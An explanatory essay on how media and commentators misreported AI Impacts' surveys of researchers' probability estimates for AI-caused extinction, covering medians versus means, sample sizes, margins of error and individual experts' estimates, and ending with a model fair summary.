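In early January 2024, Scientific American found that the headlines about the 2023 survey all gave some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number is right, but the wording suggests that researchers agreed on it, when about a quarter of them probably answered 1% or less and another quarter 20% or more. Scientific American's own article has a better version a few paragraphs later, which is that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. This wording is hardly any longer and doesn't imply a consensus.

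The headlines also dropped "disempowerment" from the question. Katja Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that shortening the outcome to "extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind. She says more of them may have done so than one would expect, because the two words may suggest different causes.

*AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post about the 2023 results, objects to both 5% and 10% as summaries because so few answers fall between them. Its author puts the "real" median at about 8% and would summarize the four ESPAI questions with a median of 5% to 10% and a mean of 9% to 19%, depending on the question. The post also calls "one in ten" a little loose but closer to the truth than 5%. That seems fair as a description of general concern across the four questions, though 5% is the median for three of them.

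### "Half of AI researchers"

This statement originated with the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question in 2022. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the general question. AI Impacts noted in its first report that the difference could be noise. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, added that the two questions went to different people and that the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%.

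In early 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, presented a talk to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The web page for the recording, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists as its first takeaway that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they can't control AI. In the talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, Harris and Raskin make the claim twice in a row, then ask whether you would board a plane if half of the engineers who made it said there was a 10% chance of everybody going down.

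Other people then repeated the claim in altered forms. Sundin collected some of these versions in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a critical article from May 2023. In *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark left out the part about control, which turned the claim into one about extinction from AI in general. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* of "over 700" academics, which is roughly the size of the whole 2022 sample and more than four times the number who answered the question.

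A television interview with Harris and Raskin stayed closer to the data. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, the presenter, Lester Holt, said that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. That matches the result of the long-run impact question, where 48% of 559 respondents gave such an outcome a probability of at least 10%. Raskin then returned to the plane analogy, which uses the figure of 50% of engineers.

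Sundin mainly objects that the loss-of-control question had a 4% response rate, since only 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted answered it. But most of the others never saw the question, and Grace replies in the FAQ that random assignment keeps the smaller group representative of everyone who took part. People who weren't shown the question didn't decline to answer it, so the relevant response rate is the 17% for the whole survey. That rate leaves plenty of room for non-response bias, but no more on this question than on any other.

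Random assignment doesn't remove sampling error, which depends on how many people answered. By Sundin's count, 81 of the 162 gave 10% or more. The margin of error on that share is about eight percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been 42% or 58%. "Half" is a fair summary, but the sample was far too small to show whether the true share was above or below half, which determines whether the median is 10% or something lower. If one of the 81 had answered 5% instead, the median would probably have been 5%. Dividing a small sample further widens the margin, which would be about 15 points among 40 respondents from one region.

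In 2023 AI Impacts asked a much larger group the same question, and 51% of 661 people answered 10% or more. So the claim has held up well as a description of the people who take the survey, although Harris and Raskin based it on only 162 answers.

Sundin also complains that they picked the question with the higher median. They did, but the choice matters less than the medians of 10% and 5% suggest. If they had used the general question from 2023, they would have had to say "nearly half" instead of "half".

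The claim that the surveys represent "AI researchers" is weaker. Sundin objects that authors from two machine learning conferences don't represent the field. The 2023 survey covered six venues, but Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that it left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell ignored her invitation and suspected that people with less email to answer, often junior ones, were more likely to reply. Seniority made little difference to the answers, so correcting for an excess of junior respondents would probably change little, but we don't know how the ethics researchers would have answered.

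Sundin shows how easily someone could build the opposite slogan from the same survey. In 2022, 110 people put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or more, and only 50 people did so for an extremely bad one. Sundin's mock headline, that AI researchers see a 50% chance of AI leading to paradise, attributes the view of a fifth of the respondents to all of them. Sundin's serious alternative, that twice as many researchers believe in a good outcome as in a bad one, isn't much better, because at least 71% of respondents gave neither extreme a 50% chance.

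Sundin objects to the plane comparison because the plane doesn't exist yet. He argues that nobody in 2023 knew how to build the kind of AI in question, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. That is a good reason to distrust the number, but researchers' ignorance does not make the technology any safer. The argument is also weaker now than in 2023, since by September 2026 Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research. A simpler problem with the comparison is that it leaves out the engineers who see no danger. In 2022, a quarter of respondents to the long-run impact question gave the worst outcome no chance.

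### "Few researchers worry about extinction"

People can cite two reassuring results from the University College London survey. Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of written answers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still see a real chance of a very bad outcome, as many of the ESPAI's optimists did. The words "as their main worry" make the statement true, but they also change its meaning.

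Grace writes in the FAQ that one reason to survey researchers is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The public could take a good deal of comfort from that if it were true, she writes, but even very rough answers are enough to show that it isn't.

Reports can also make the concern look newer than it is. Sandle presents the latest survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but according to the ESPAI's figures, it had spread that far years earlier.

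### Mistakes in news reports

Some articles misreported the figures. Felton (2024) wrote in the IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that the "mean prediction" was 5% on both the general and the hundred-year questions. Those are the medians. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, and a reader who takes 5% for the average cannot tell that many estimates were much higher. Felton also repeats an error from the researchers' paper, quoting its statement that 41% to 51% gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. The correct wording is "at least 10%".

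Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In fact, 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the non-zero group would also include anyone who answered 1%. In a photo caption in the same article, Gizmodo also wrote that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance to losing control of AI with fatal results, when 51% did. Gizmodo Australia applied the 5% figure to AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the median answer to the question about control was 10%.

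All but one of these mistakes make researchers look less worried than they were. The exception is "greater than 10 percent", which slightly overstates their concern. The changes that Tegmark and Harari made, by contrast, strengthened the case for worry. With so few examples, this pattern may be a coincidence.

### One researcher's estimate

In September 2026, the number in the news was one person's estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The figure appeared in headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

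Hubinger's estimate is much more extreme than it may look beside the ESPAI's hundred-year question, on which 41% of respondents answered 10% or more. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while the ESPAI question allows a hundred years and also counts disempowerment. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to a 65% risk over a century, and a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 1% per decade. Hubinger may think that most of the danger lies in the next few years, in which case the figure for the century would be well below 65%.

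Journalists often list individuals' estimates of the chance of "doom" side by side. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, says only that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such a list can't replace a survey, because the people on it are chosen for their fame or striking opinions and, as Scribner notes, some of them mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation. The ESPAI invites people regardless of their opinions, and everyone who gets a question sees the same wording.

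An individual's estimate has one advantage over a median, because others can ask that person for reasons. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Outsiders can investigate that claim, and it would matter even if the 10% estimate were badly wrong.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses estimates like Hubinger's as "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that the chance of dying in a plane crash can be calculated from a century of safety records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is nothing to calculate from, and the number's authority comes from the reputation of the person who gives it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that the public will hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team and assume that it is an expert estimate. Hinton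 has offered a number himself but largely agrees, and told CNN that anybody who gives one is "really just making a wild guess".

Shendruk extends the criticism to surveys, arguing that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. This is a sound warning against reading the ESPAI's 5% as a measurement of the risk. But the survey also measures what researchers think, and for that purpose their answers are the data. Of 1,321 people, 47% answered 10% or more, which is an ordinary statistic about their opinions even if none of them can predict the future accurately.

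Grace points out in the FAQ that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on some guess about the future, whether or not it states one. She would treat the survey's numbers as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, rather than act on the exact percentages.

Shendruk's article quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then misstates it as "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the estimate far more alarming.

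### What a fair report should state

Most of the problems in these examples come from leaving out one of a few facts. Readers need to know who answered, how many answered that particular question, when they answered, and what share of those invited took part. They need the outcome in the survey's words, along with any cause, time limit or assumption in the question. They also need to know whether the figure is a median, a mean or a share of respondents, and roughly how widely the answers varied.

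A longer article should also mention who ran the survey and who paid for it, so that readers can judge for themselves whether the funding introduced bias. Scientific American reported that some of AI Impacts' money comes from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replies in the FAQ that this kind of work is easy to fund, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias for the funders' sake.

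The essentials fit into a short paragraph. For the general question, it could read:

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part.
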